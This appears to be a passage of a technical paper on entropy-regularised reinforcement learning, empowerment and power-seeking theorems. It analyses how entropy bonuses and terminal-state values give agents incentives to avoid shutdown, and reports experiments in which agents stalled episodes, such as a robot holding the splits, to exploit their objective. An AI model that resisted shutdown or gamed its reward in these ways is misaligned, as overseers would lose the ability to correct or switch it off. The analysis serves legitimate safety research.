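One way to avoid an arbitrary choice is to treat an end state like any other state and apply the soft Bellman equation to it. If the agent has n₊ actions there, all of them returning it to the same state with no reward, then V₊ = α log n₊ + γV₊, and so

V₊ = α log n₊/(1 − γ).

Having only one available action gives an entropy bonus of zero, while having four gives 13.9. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues allow only the action "stay" in an end state, so their agents avoid death. They regard this as a survival instinct implicit in the objective.

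Leaving out ineffective actions after shutdown is reasonable in a model of an animal, but less obviously so for a machine. While the agent is running, an entropy bonus counts actions regardless of what they achieve, so it seems inconsistent to stop counting ineffective ones at shutdown. The designer may still have good reasons to do so, but the agent's tendency to avoid shutdown then comes partly from this decision about the menu.

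Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also consider changing the reference penalty so that the reference covers the same set of actions in every state, including end states. They note that this turns the penalty back into their entropy objective, and object that it is hard to justify a reference containing actions the agent cannot take. This is a sound objection to the interpretation, but the mathematics still works, and a designer could easily end up with such a reference by accident, for instance by applying one fixed reference to a machine that can lose some of its controls.

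Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, show how much such a choice can matter in active inference, a related theory. Active inference describes agents that try to reach preferred states and reduce their uncertainty, and it scores actions by a cost called expected free energy. Their simulated agent moves around a small grid with two uncertain food sources and dies when its energy runs out, so they must assign a cost to death. They derive a consistent figure in the same way as above. If death incurs the same cost at every step forever, the total is that cost divided by 1 − γ, which comes to about 1,382 under the preferences they gave the agent.

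Mylonas and Moreno-Bote tried penalties for death of 0, 100 and 1,382. Unless the agent's choices were close to deterministic, a penalty of zero rewarded starving, because the agent ranked a nearly dead state above a well-fed one. At 1,382 the agent lived long but became rigid and stayed within a small part of the grid. The paper uses 100 for its main results because the agent then both survived and explored. By the same formula, 100 implies a much weaker dislike of death than the agent's stated preferences do. For the maximum entropy agent, they set the value of death to zero, which is consistent with death leaving only one action.

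Most reinforcement learning code sets the value after an episode ends to zero, whatever the objective. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) calls this an implicit bias. Zero is too low an estimate if rewards are usually positive and too high if they are usually negative, in which case the agent may seek out endings that count as failures. The paper proposes setting the value deliberately low, whatever the sign of the rewards. This makes sense for a robot that should learn not to fall over, but applied to an off switch, it would give the agent a reason to resist shutdown.

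*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a 2023 paper on reward functions learned from human preferences, gives a more exact condition based on loops, which are stretches of behavior that begin and end in the same state. In a deterministic task without discounting, an agent finishes if every loop has a negative total reward, but never finishes if some loop has a positive total, because it can repeat that loop forever. Across 1,080 runs, the sign of the best loop's total strongly predicted where performance deviated. An entropy bonus adds a positive amount to every step of a loop, so it can make a loop that loses reward worth repeating.

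### Experiments with episodes that can end

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, built a task in which this happens. An agent starts at the left end of a chain of five positions and can move left or right. Each step gives a reward of −0.05 until the agent reaches the right end, where the episode finishes. Its action is a number between −1 and 1, and only values of at least 0.8 move it right. A uniformly random action has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69 nats. With α fixed at 0.2, the entropy bonus is about 0.14 per step, so each step of random action yields a net gain of about 0.09.

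Soft actor-critic made hardly any progress with this fixed temperature, and its value estimates kept rising. The researchers call this reward inflation, because the bonus raises the rewards before the end of an episode but not after it. With α adjusted automatically, the algorithm eventually learned to finish every time, but it needed more experience than two variants that treated entropy differently. The incentive to stall disappears only when the bonus per step falls below 0.05, which for a fully random policy means an α below 0.072.

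A penalty for diverging from a uniform reference policy would reverse the incentive here. An agent that acts at random would still lose 0.05 per step, or about 5 in total if it never exits. An agent that heads straight for the exit uses only the top tenth of the action range, a divergence of log 10, which adds a penalty of 0.46 per step to the 0.05. It loses about 2 over the four steps this takes, so even this crude policy is better than staying.

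Yu and colleagues then made the right end an ordinary position where the agent could remain without penalty, so that the task never ended. With all three versions of the algorithm, the agent learned the best behavior and spent 47 of the 50 steps in each trial at that position. The training code estimated values as though the task would continue past 50 steps, so the time limit did not count as an end. As the theory predicts, the same constant that had stopped the agent from finishing did not prevent the best behavior once the end state was gone.

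A second test used a simulated two-legged robot, which earned up to 300 points for walking to a distant goal and lost 100 if it fell. After about a million steps of training, the version with the ordinary entropy bonus began doing the splits and holding them until the time limit of 1,600 steps. The robot has four motors, so at the initial temperature of 1 a fully random step can earn up to 4 × 0.69 = 2.8 points in bonus, and just over a hundred such steps can earn as much as walking the entire course. The bonus had faded by about 1.2 million steps of training, but the robot was still doing the splits at 2 million.

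The 100-point penalty alone probably doesn't explain the splits. A robot on the ground with its legs apart cannot fall and so avoids the penalty, but the other two versions faced the same penalty and soon abandoned the behavior. SACZero subtracts a running average from the entropy bonus so that the bonus averages zero. SACLite uses entropy to keep the current choice random but leaves it out of the estimates of future value, so the agent gains nothing from future menus or a longer episode.

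Schulman and colleagues found similar evidence in Atari games. They trained agents with three versions of Q-learning, a method that learns action values: the standard one, one with an entropy bonus and one with a uniform KL penalty. The last two differed only by the constant log n term, which they write "made a big difference" because adding a positive constant to the reward encourages longer episodes. The entropy bonus seemed to do slightly better than standard Q-learning, and the KL penalty did worse, so they suggest that the bonus's apparent benefit may have come from the constant. They ran each version only twice per game, so the ranking is tentative. In many of these games, players also score by staying alive, so a bonus for long episodes would help there for reasons that do not carry over to other tasks.

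None of these experiments involved a person trying to switch off an agent that had an incentive to continue. They show agents stalling when it improved their training objective, in environments where episodes ended with a finish line, a fall or a lost game. The same incentive could affect how an agent treats an off switch only if the agent had some experience or model of shutdown as an end state.

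### When the entropy bonus is negative

For a finite menu, entropy is never negative, so an entropy bonus can only favor a longer run. Continuous actions have differential entropy, −∫ π(a) log π(a) da, which uses a probability density instead of probabilities. This entropy can be negative because a density can be greater than 1, which makes its logarithm positive.

A uniform choice over an interval of width w has a differential entropy of log w. That is 0.69 for the range from −1 to 1, zero for a range of width 1, and −1.61 for the range from −0.1 to 0.1. A bell curve has negative entropy when its standard deviation is below about 0.24. When a policy's entropy is negative, the entropy bonus becomes a penalty at every step, which gives the agent a reason to end the episode early. Yu and colleagues describe this as the opposite form of reward inflation, where an agent that should stay alive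 may terminate too soon.

Soft actor-critic often adjusts its temperature so that the policy's entropy approaches a target, and Hussing and colleagues note that this target is often minus the number of action dimensions. For a robot with six motors, the target is −6 nats. At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the entropy term at this target would subtract 0.6 per step, for a discounted total of 60 over an endless run. Early in training, while the policy is still close to uniform on a range from −1 to 1, the same robot receives a bonus of up to 0.42 per step for staying on. The entropy term therefore goes from rewarding the robot for staying on to penalizing it, although the designer has changed neither the task nor the objective.

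Like the soft value itself, the incentive depends on the units of the motor commands. If the designer rescales each command to run from −0.5 to 0.5, the range has width 1 and the largest possible entropy is zero. Differential entropy then equals minus the KL divergence from a uniform policy, so the entropy bonus is a uniform reference penalty. If the range is instead −1 to 1, the agent receives an extra 0.69α per motor at every step for the same movements.

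A KL divergence does not have this problem, because it depends on the ratio π(a)/π₀(a), and a change of units multiplies both densities by the same factor. A designer who uses a reference penalty still has to choose the reference and decide how to treat end states, but the agent's preference between running and shutdown no longer depends on the units of its motor commands.

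## How soft value differs from empowerment

In the shutdown example, an entropy bonus rewarded the agent for choosing among four actions that did nothing. Empowerment measures an agent's options by the effects of its actions, so actions that have no effect add nothing to it.

### Empowerment as a channel capacity

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), treat an agent's body and surroundings as a communication channel. The agent sends a signal by choosing its next n actions and receives one by observing the state that results. The mutual information between the two is

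I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A),

the uncertainty about the resulting state S′ minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the action sequence A. Some ways of choosing actions convey more information than others. The n-step empowerment of a state is the most that any of them can convey:

Empₙ(s) = max I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁; Sₜ₊ₙ),

where the maximum runs over all probability distributions over action sequences. Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of the channel. Klyubin and colleagues measure it in bits. The figures here are in nats, to match the entropy bonus (one bit is 0.69 nats).

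In a deterministic world, knowing the actions leaves no uncertainty about the result, so the second term is zero. The agent's actions then convey the most information when every state it can reach is equally likely. The agent can achieve this, for example, by picking one action sequence that leads to each state and choosing among those sequences with equal probability. So n-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent could be in after exactly n steps.

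A robot on a large open floor can move one square in any of four directions or stay where it is. In ten steps, it has nearly ten million possible action sequences but can end on only 221 squares. Its ten-step empowerment is log 221 = 5.4 nats, whereas choosing uniformly at random at every step gives a total action entropy of 10 × log 5 = 16.1 nats. Over a hundred steps, empowerment is 9.9 nats and action entropy is 161 nats. *Keep Your Options Open* notes that empowerment on a uniform grid grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, but jumps when the agent looks enough steps ahead to include reaching something new, such as an object it can manipulate.

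The two measures differ even more for the delivery robot with 28 routes to one customer. A random choice among the routes has an entropy of log 28 = 3.3 nats, but the robot's eight-step empowerment is zero, since every route ends at the customer. Over four steps it can reach three different intersections, so its four-step empowerment is log 3 = 1.1 nats.

Turner and colleagues object that the choice of n, the number of steps the agent looks ahead, is arbitrary, and that the result may depend on whether n is even. Suppose a robot must alternate between a hallway and either of two rooms. If it starts in the hallway, it can be in either room after an odd number of steps, but only in the hallway after an even number. Its empowerment is therefore log 2 when n is odd and zero when n is even, however large n is.

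The action sequences in the definition of empowerment are hypothetical. *Empowerment: An Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) explains that the measure concerns an agent's potential to change its future, whether or not the agent uses that potential. An agent can therefore follow a fixed routine and still be highly empowered, but a maximum entropy agent gets its bonus only when it actually chooses at random.

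In the standard calculation, the agent also commits to all n actions in advance. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two buttons opens which of two doors. If the robot sees the result before it presses a button, it can enter whichever room it likes. But the standard calculation has it choose a button before the toss, so its choice carries no information about the room it ends up in, and its empowerment over the two steps is zero. Klyubin and colleagues note that one can extend the definition to let the agent react, although this makes the computation harder.

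Effects that the agent cannot perceive don't count toward empowerment either, so an agent could have a great deal of influence and very little empowerment. In the 2005 paper, Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a person who can make a particular neuron in their own brain fire. A neurosurgeon could observe this control, but if the person never perceives the result, it adds nothing to their empowerment.

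### Duplicate and random actions

Suppose five buttons open the same door. An agent that presses one at random has an action entropy of log 5 = 1.61 nats, so an entropy bonus with α = 0.1 adds 0.16 to its reward. Its empowerment is zero, because the door opens whichever button it presses. Klyubin and colleagues write that actions with the same effect are "just one logical action".

Now suppose that pressing any of the buttons opens one of five doors at random, with the same probabilities for every button. The action entropy is again 1.61. The entropy of the next state is also 1.61, and it is still 1.61 when we know which button the agent pressed, so the mutual information is 1.61 − 1.61 = 0.

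A partly reliable control adds some empowerment, but less than a fully reliable one. If each button opens its own door 80% of the time and each of the other four doors 5% of the time, knowing which button was pressed leaves 0.78 nats of uncertainty about which door opens. Empowerment is then 0.83 nats, about as much as 2.3 perfectly reliable buttons would give.

Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a repair for duplicate actions. They replace the entropy of the action with the entropy of the next state, which they call transition entropy. In a deterministic world, this means replacing −log π(a|s) in the bonus with

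−log( π(a|s) + η(s, a) ),

where η(s, a) is the total probability of all other actions that lead to the same next state. The bonus is then the same as if all those actions were one. In their example, two of three actions lead to the same state. An agent that maximizes action entropy takes each action a third of the time and so enters the shared state two thirds of the time. An agent that maximizes transition entropy enters it half the time.

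With this repair, adding a copy of the best action in the earlier three-action example no longer raises the soft value if both copies lead to the same state.

The agent only has to learn which actions could have caused the change from one state to the next, rather than predict what each action will do. In one test, the researchers added copies of the action "right" to a four-room maze with the start at the bottom right and the goal at the top left. They found that the correction helped in general and was crucial where actions were redundant.

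But the repair covers only one step ahead. The delivery robot's two moves always lead to different intersections, so its transition entropy equals its action entropy, and all 28 routes still count. The repair also depends on what the designer includes in the state. If the state records which button the agent pressed last, the five buttons on one door count as five again. Empowerment also depends on what is included. Klyubin and colleagues point out that turning a page with the left or right hand gives the same result if the agent senses only the page, but different results if it also feels its hands move.

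When outcomes are random, transition entropy has two parts:

H(S′) = H(S′|A) + I(A; S′).

The first part is noise from the environment, and the second is the information that the action carries about the next state. Baram and colleagues leave the noise out of their algorithm because it is hard to estimate and undesirable in an agent that is supposed to control something. The second part is mutual information, and its largest possible value in a state equals the one-step empowerment.

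### Adding up over time

The soft Bellman equation works because entropy is additive across steps. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that entropy is the only measure of this kind that meets three conditions: less probable paths count for more, the measure is smooth, and the average for two steps equals the sum of the averages for each. The contribution of a path with probability p must then be −k log p, for some positive k.

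Mutual information does not add up in this way, as they show with a counterexample. An agent has only one possible first action, after which chance puts it in one of two states with equal probability. In one state it chooses between two actions with equal probability, and in the other it always takes a third. Each of these three actions leads to a different state. The first step carries no information, because the agent has no choice, and the second carries 0.35 nats on average. But the mutual information between all the actions and all the states is 1.04 nats. The extra 0.69 arises because the second action reveals which state chance put the agent in, and this counts as information even though the agent had no influence over it.

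With n-step empowerment, which takes only the final state into account, the error can be in the opposite direction. The robot on the open floor has a one-step empowerment of log 5 at every step, which adds up to 16.1 over ten steps. Its ten-step empowerment is only 5.4, because a step west undoes a step east.

N-step empowerment therefore cannot be written as a sum of rewards for each step, which is the form the Bellman equation requires. Instead, the agent usually computes the empowerment of every state it could enter next and moves to the one with the highest. In simulations, this tends to keep the agent near a few states.

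### A positive or negative weight on noise

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues give the entropy of the environment's response a weight of its own, β, so that each step pays

α H(A|s) + β H(S′|s, a).

With β = 0, this is the ordinary entropy bonus. A positive β makes noisy places attractive, so the turntable at the entrance to the hall now gives the agent a bonus of β log 10. A negative β penalizes noise, and they describe α = 1 with β = −1 as an approximation to empowerment.

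The approximation corrects for noise but not for duplicate actions, because it uses H(A) where mutual information uses H(S′). The table gives the bonus in nats for one uniformly random choice with α = 1.

| Situation | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = −1 | Transition entropy | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five buttons, each opens its own door | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| The same, but 80% reliable | 1.61 | 2.39 | 0.83 | 1.61 | 0.83 |
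| Five buttons, all open the same door | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0 | 0 |
| Five buttons, all open a random door | 1.61 | 3.22 | 0 | 1.61 | 0 |
| No choice, a random door opens | 0 | 1.61 | −1.61 | 1.61 | 0 |

With β = 1, the agent gets the highest reward from the buttons that open a random door, even though they give it no control. With β = −1, it gets no reward from those buttons, but it still gets the full 1.61 from five buttons that all open the same door.

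### Reward and empowerment in one equation

Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, get around the problem of additivity by adding up one-step empowerment over time. With α as the weight on empowerment, their equation is

V(s) = max Σ π(a|s) [ r(s, a) + E( α log( q(a|s, s′)/π(a|s) ) + γV(s′) ) ].

The maximum is over the policy π and over q, an estimate of which action led from s to s′. The best q is the true probability under the policy, and the log ratio then averages out to the mutual information between the action and the next state. Solving for the policy gives

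V(s) = α log Σ exp( ( r(s, a) + α E[log q(a|s, s′)] + γ E[V(s′)] ) / α ).

This is the soft value with one extra term, α E[log q]. The term is zero when the next state reveals which action the agent took, and negative otherwise. If an agent presses the five buttons on one door equally often, q is 1/5, so each of the five exponentials shrinks to a fifth of its size and together they count as one action.

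The best policy depends on q and the best q depends on the policy, so the algorithm updates each in turn until neither changes. Leibfried and colleagues prove that the resulting values are unique and that repeated updates converge to them.

Other choices of q turn the equation into the objectives of the previous sections. Setting q to 1 everywhere gives the entropy bonus, and setting it to a fixed policy π₀ gives the reference penalty. Leibfried and colleagues say that a uniform q yields entropy regularization, but strictly it yields the reference penalty with a uniform π₀, which can lead to different behavior than the entropy bonus.

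Adding up one-step empowerment does not give n-step empowerment. In a deterministic world without duplicate actions, q is 1 everywhere and the value equals the soft value. The delivery robot would again get credit for all 28 routes to its one customer. In their grid world, the method gave high values to open areas and low values to corners and dead ends, as n-step empowerment would. But an open area offers more routes and more destinations, so this test can't show which of them produced the high values.

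They also trained simulated robots with the combined objective. It sped up early learning in several tasks but did not consistently beat soft actor-critic. They suggest that the two goals sometimes conflict because a task can give high rewards in states with low empowerment.

### Entropy under a constraint

*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) brings the two approaches together. Mutual information also equals H(A) − H(A|S′), so an empowerment agent can be understood as making its actions as varied as possible while keeping them recognizable from their results. Equivalently, it makes the results as varied as possible while keeping them under its control.

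Maximizing path entropy appears to have no such constraint, but Kiefer argues that the models contain a hidden one. They represent death as a state with one action and no entropy. But when a real organism dies, it breaks down into its surroundings and the entropy of the whole system rises, so an agent that sought only entropy should find death attractive. The modeled agent avoids death only because the modeler has separated it from its environment in advance and given it a set of actions to lose.

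This argument is strongest for agents with a positive β. With β = 0, the default in the simulations of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, the agent gets no reward for disorder in its surroundings. But someone must still decide which actions a dead or switched-off agent has, and in the shutdown example that decision was worth 13.9 units of reward.

Empowerment doesn't depend on how many ineffective actions the designer lists for the switched-off state. Four such actions all lead to the same state, so the agent has zero empowerment, just as it would with one action. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death and expect agents that maximize empowerment to avoid it. In the shutdown example, an agent that maximized empowerment would be indifferent to shutdown, because its actions had no effect while it was running either. If they had a perceptible effect, it would have a reason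 to stay on, and the designer could not remove that reason by listing more actions for the switched-off state.

### Where the two rank states differently

For a single choice, the entropy bonus and empowerment agree when each action reliably leads to a different state and all the outcomes are equally good.

Soft value and empowerment generally measure different kinds of options. Soft value depends on how many available actions are nearly as good as the best, while empowerment depends on how many distinct outcomes the agent can bring about. If all exits are worth the same, a hall with ten doors onto one courtyard has an N_eff (effective number of near-best actions) of 10 and an empowerment of zero. A room with two doors onto different streets has an N_eff of 2 and an empowerment of 0.69 nats. An entropy bonus therefore favors the hall, while an agent that maximizes empowerment prefers the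 room.

The control room with ten levers and only one good outcome has an N_eff of about 1, but its empowerment is log 10 = 2.30, because empowerment doesn't depend on the value of the outcomes. The waiting room with ten chairs has the same empowerment if the state records where the agent sits. An agent that maximizes empowerment would have a reason to enter the control room that an entropy bonus does not provide, but it would have just as much reason to enter the waiting room.

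Neither quantity measures the ability to serve many goals. Both count the ten useless cells that lock behind the robot as ten options if the cells are equally good. POWER averages over goals, so the value it gives the cells depends on which goals are included. The cells are worth nothing if the goals are charging the battery and delivering parcels, but if every outcome has an independent random reward, as in the small calculation by Turner and colleagues, ten cells are worth as much as any other ten outcomes.

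## What the power-seeking theorems imply for soft agents

Turner and colleagues define POWER, their average of how well an agent could do under many goals, for agents whose reward R depends only on the state they are in:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ].

V*(s) is the largest discounted reward the agent can collect from s under R, and E averages over a distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, which the agent cannot change. The factor in front converts the discounted total into a per-step average, so POWER stays finite as γ approaches 1.

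In their main example, an agent at a junction can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and it can never come back. Each state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent stays in one state forever, so POWER there is 1/2. In the right-hand room it can settle in the better of two states, so POWER is 2/3. In the left-hand room it can stay in one state but must leave the other after each visit, so it can collect that other state's reward at most every other step. POWER there falls toward 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

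### What "most reward functions" means

These figures depend on which reward functions are averaged. If the only one gives a reward of 1 for being shut down and 0 for everything else, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore look for results that hold for any starting reward function, and they get them by counting permutations. A permutation keeps the list of rewards but changes which state gets which reward.

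In Thorstad's example for the same junction, shutdown is worth 3, two states on the left are worth 2 each, two on the right are worth 1 each, and the rest are worth nothing. An agent with these values shuts down. If we swap the values of shutdown and one of the states worth 1, the agent goes right. If we instead swap the values of shutdown and a suitable state worth 2, the agent goes left.

Suppose that going right offers everything that going left does, after a relabeling of the states, and possibly more. Turner and colleagues prove that going right is then optimal for at least as many permutations of a reward function as going left. If a permutation makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their counterparts on the right gives a permutation that makes right strictly better. Different starting permutations give different results, so right is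 strictly better for at least as many permutations as left is.

The count gives every permutation the same weight, although Turner and colleagues note that designers may be more likely to specify some than others. The theorem also requires a fork where no other action leads into either region. A version with weaker conditions holds for agents that maximize average reward over an endless run. If there are several states where such an agent could stay forever, then for any one of them, the agent ends up somewhere else under most permutations. Shutdown is one such state, so these agents tend to avoid it.

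An action that leads to more POWER isn't always more likely to be optimal. In another of the paper's small environments, going north keeps three final states within reach, while going northeast keeps only two of those three. With random rewards, north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and northeast to 2/3. But north is a detour on the way to the two shared states, so it is optimal only when the third state is best, which happens a third of the time. With an entropy bonus, the detours add value as extra routes, so a soft agent could go north where a reward maximizer would go northeast.

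### Soft value as an average over disturbed values

POWER averages an agent's best result over goals it might have had, while the soft value averages the best result over random disturbances to the values of a single goal.

The disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. The probability that a draw ε is at most x is exp(−exp(−x/α)), which gives a mean of 0.577α and a standard deviation of 1.28α. Suppose an agent adds an independent draw to the value of each action and then takes the action with the largest sum. The probability that every sum is at most x is a product over actions:

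Π exp(−exp(−(x − Q(a))/α)) = exp(−exp(−x/α) Σ exp(Q(a)/α)) = exp(−exp(−(x − V)/α)),

where V = α log Σ exp(Q(a)/α) is the soft value. The largest sum therefore has a Gumbel distribution too, shifted by V, and

V = E[ max (Q(a) + ε(a)) ] − 0.577α.

Each action also has the largest sum with exactly its softmax probability, so economists can interpret the same formula as a model of human choice. For the three actions worth 1.0, 0.95 and 0.5 at α = 0.1, the largest sum averages 1.106. Subtracting 0.058 gives 1.048, the soft value found earlier.

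An extra action raises this average because it sometimes turns out to be the best, and an extra outcome raises POWER for the same reason. The long tail of the Gumbel distribution lets the soft value keep growing as equally good actions are added, while the best of many uniform rewards levels off.

But the disturbances stay centered on what the agent actually values. The agent seldom chooses an action that is 5α worse than the best, whereas POWER gives full weight to goals this agent will never have. The disturbances also apply to actions rather than outcomes. Five buttons that open the same door get five separate draws, but the room behind the door has only one reward under any given goal, so its POWER is the same with five buttons as with one.

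The soft Bellman equation also uses new random disturbances at every step, and the agent sees them only when it reaches the state in question. This gives it a reason to stay flexible, because the next draw may favor something else. In POWER, the agent knows its goal from the start and keeps it. In the waiting room with ten chairs, an agent with a fixed random goal picks its favorite chair and stays there, so its POWER is 10/11 however long it waits. A maximum entropy agent that finds the chairs equally comfortable gains another α log 10 at every step.

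A soft agent therefore values options as if it expected its preferences to vary by about α from one moment to the next. This gives it a much narrower reason to want options than it would have if it knew nothing about its goal.

### Larger sets win for most permutations

The theorems so far are about optimal agents, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that optimality isn't needed. The results depend instead on a property called retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if, whenever it favors A, some permutation of its utilities makes it favor B.

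In the power-seeking theorems, a set of outcomes B contains n copies of a set A if n different swaps of outcomes each carry A into B without disturbing the other copies or changing which outcomes are available. One of the decision rules the theorems cover is Boltzmann rationality, which selects an outcome with probability proportional to exp(utility/α). Under this rule, if B contains n copies of A, then at least n times as many permutations of the utilities make B more probable than A as make A more probable than B.

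Their example comes from the video game Pac-Man. Going left leads to death by a ghost, and going right leads to either a cherry or an apple. The two fruit outcomes contain two copies of the ghost outcome. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. The table gives the probability that the agent ends up with a fruit. Turner and Tadepalli report the column for α = 1, and the other columns follow from the same formula.

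| Utility of the ghost | Permutations | α = 1 | α = 10 | α = 20 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | over 99.9% | 81.4% | 74.6% | 68.3% |
| 5 | 2 | 99.3% | 69.3% | 67.4% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.7% | 49.4% | 58.1% | 65.0% |

At α = 1, the fruits win in four of the six permutations, exactly the two-to-one ratio the theorem guarantees. Above α ≈ 10.4, they win in all six.

Each column averages 2/3, at every temperature, because averaging over all permutations makes the three outcomes interchangeable. Each outcome gets a third of the probability, so the two fruits together get two thirds. The same is true of any rule that always picks an outcome and treats outcomes differently only if their utilities differ. A perfect maximizer averages 2/3, and so does an agent that ignores utilities. Turner and Tadepalli point out that even an agent that *minimizes* utility prefers the fruits in four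 cases out of six.

Temperature therefore doesn't change the average tendency toward the larger set, only how that tendency is spread over goals. At α = 1, an agent that likes the ghost best goes to the ghost, and any other agent almost certainly avoids it. At α = 100, every agent avoids it about two thirds of the time. If the designer knows the agent's goal, its behavior is much easier to predict and correct at α = 1.

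### From outcomes to whole paths

A maximum entropy agent chooses actions one at a time, whereas the theorem is about a choice among outcomes. The two are equivalent in a deterministic world with no discounting and a fixed end. Multiplying the agent's softmax probabilities along a path cancels the soft values of the states in between, so the agent takes each complete path with probability proportional to exp(return/α). This is Boltzmann choice over complete paths, with the return as the utility. At the fork in the robot's building, the ten routes through the hall contain ten copies of the single route through the corridor. Whatever the eleven returns are, at least ten times as many ways of assigning them to the routes make the hall likelier as make the corridor likelier.

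This assumes that every path can have its own return. If all ten doors of the hall open onto one courtyard, and only the final location carries a reward, there are just two outcomes to permute: the courtyard and the street at the end of the corridor. Neither contains more copies than the other, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a lean toward the hall. But if the two outcomes are worth 1 and 0.9 and α is 0.1, the maximum entropy agent enters the hall 96% of the time when the courtyard is worth 1, and 79% of the time when it is worth 0.9. The agent favors the hall under both permutations only because of the entropy bonus, since the hall gives it no more control over where it ends up.

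With discounting or chance events, the path probabilities no longer simplify in this way, but a weaker result still holds. Suppose the region on the right contains a copy of the region on the left, with the same actions and probabilities, plus some extra actions. Adding an action to a finite set can only raise the log-sum-exp. So if the two regions exchange rewards, the right-hand region is worth at least as much as the left-hand one was before, and the pairing argument still works. For at least half of the permutations that don't produce a tie, the soft agent prefers the side with more actions.

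This argument fails under a reference penalty, because an extra action can then lower a state's value. The Pac-Man position can be treated as two decisions, left or right and then cherry or apple, with a uniform reference at each. Suppose the utilities are 10, 9.9 and 0, and α = 1. When the ghost is worth 9.9 and the fruits are worth 10 and 0, going right has a value of only 9.31, because the reference puts half its probability on the worthless fruit. The agent therefore goes left to the ghost 64% of the time. The ghost is the more probable result in four of the six permutations of these utilities, whereas a reward maximizer or an agent with an entropy bonus would prefer the fruits in four.

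This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires outcomes to be interchangeable apart from their utilities. Here they aren't, because the reference policy gives the ghost a probability of 1/2 and each fruit 1/4. An entropy bonus weights all complete paths equally, while a reference policy that chooses uniformly at each step gives less weight to paths that pass through states with many options.

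### When the temperature is very high

As α grows, the exponentials all approach 1 and the returns stop affecting the agent's choice. In this limit, if every path has the same number of steps, a maximum entropy agent chooses uniformly among complete paths. A region with ten times as many paths as another is therefore ten times as likely to be chosen under every reward function.

Choosing a random path is different from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli make a similar distinction between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random. At the fork, an agent that picks randomly at each step turns right half the time, but one that picks randomly among routes turns right 10/11 of the time, and it has to know the building's layout to do so. Under a uniform reference penalty, a very high temperature makes the agent pick randomly at each step, so it doesn't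 favor the hall.

Turner and Tadepalli's larger example is Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game set in a temple full of traps. Within 1,000 steps, a player who leaves the first room can reach far more distinct final screens than one who stays, so a procedure that picks a final screen at random and steers toward it will nearly always leave the room.

The result depends on what the agent is choosing among. Suppose a game starts with five available actions, and only "down" avoids death. An agent that picks an action by its immediate reward will choose a fatal one under at least four times as many permutations of the rewards as it chooses "down". An agent that compares final screens will go down under most permutations, because survival leads to more final screens. A maximum entropy agent counts future paths, so it also favors survival, unless the designer gives it many actions after death.

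As the weight on entropy grows without bound, the agent becomes willing to give up almost any reward to reach a region with more paths. Reaching that region lets it bring about many outcomes, but it chooses evenly among the paths there, so it doesn't steer the world toward any particular outcome.

### Satisficers and quantilizers

Researchers have proposed other ways to make an agent optimize less hard, and Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers two of them.

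A satisficer picks at random among all options that are good enough. With the Pac-Man utilities of 10, 5 and 0 and a threshold of 3, two outcomes always qualify. In the two permutations where the ghost is worth 0, both are fruits, so the agent certainly survives. In the other four, one is the ghost and the other a fruit, and the agent is equally likely to pick either. This satisfies the theorem, which compares only the number of permutations where a fruit is more likely (two) with the number where the ghost is more likely (zero). The average probability of a fruit is again 2/3.

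A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over options, such as what a person might do, and draws at random from the best fraction q of it. Turner and Tadepalli prove their result for a uniform base, and it can fail for other bases. Suppose the base puts 90% on the ghost and 5% on each fruit, and q is 1/2. The quantilizer then goes to the ghost with probability 80%, 90% or 100%, depending on whether the ghost is worth 0, 5 or 10, so the ghost is more likely than the two fruits combined in all six permutations. A quantilizer can't make any option more than 1/q times as probable as it was under the base, so here the fruits can never have more than 20% between them.

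An agent that optimizes less hard therefore still tends toward larger sets of outcomes, as long as every outcome starts with the same weight. A base distribution or reference policy that favors the smaller set can remove this tendency. For an agent that should accept being switched off, what that distribution or policy does about the off switch may matter more than how soft the agent is.

### Objections to counting goals

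Thorstad objects that permuting an agent's values doesn't show how the agent will act, because it acts on the values it actually has. He gives the example of a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options produces many more permutations that favor crime, but it doesn't make this person any more likely to commit a crime. Likewise, if training taught an agent reasonably well, its preference for shutdown over harming people need not be a matter of luck.

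The best reply is that the permutations represent an observer's ignorance about what training will produce. Tarsney argues that if most goals lead to some tendency, it is hard to be very confident before deployment that a new agent lacks it. But he says he has not argued that the goals of real AI agents will be anything like random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but say it may still be hard to find one without bad incentives. That is plausible, but it does not follow from the theorem.

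The objection is weaker when the agent has an entropy bonus. The Gumbel disturbances are then part of the agent's actual objective, so its preference for having more options does not depend on goals it might have had.

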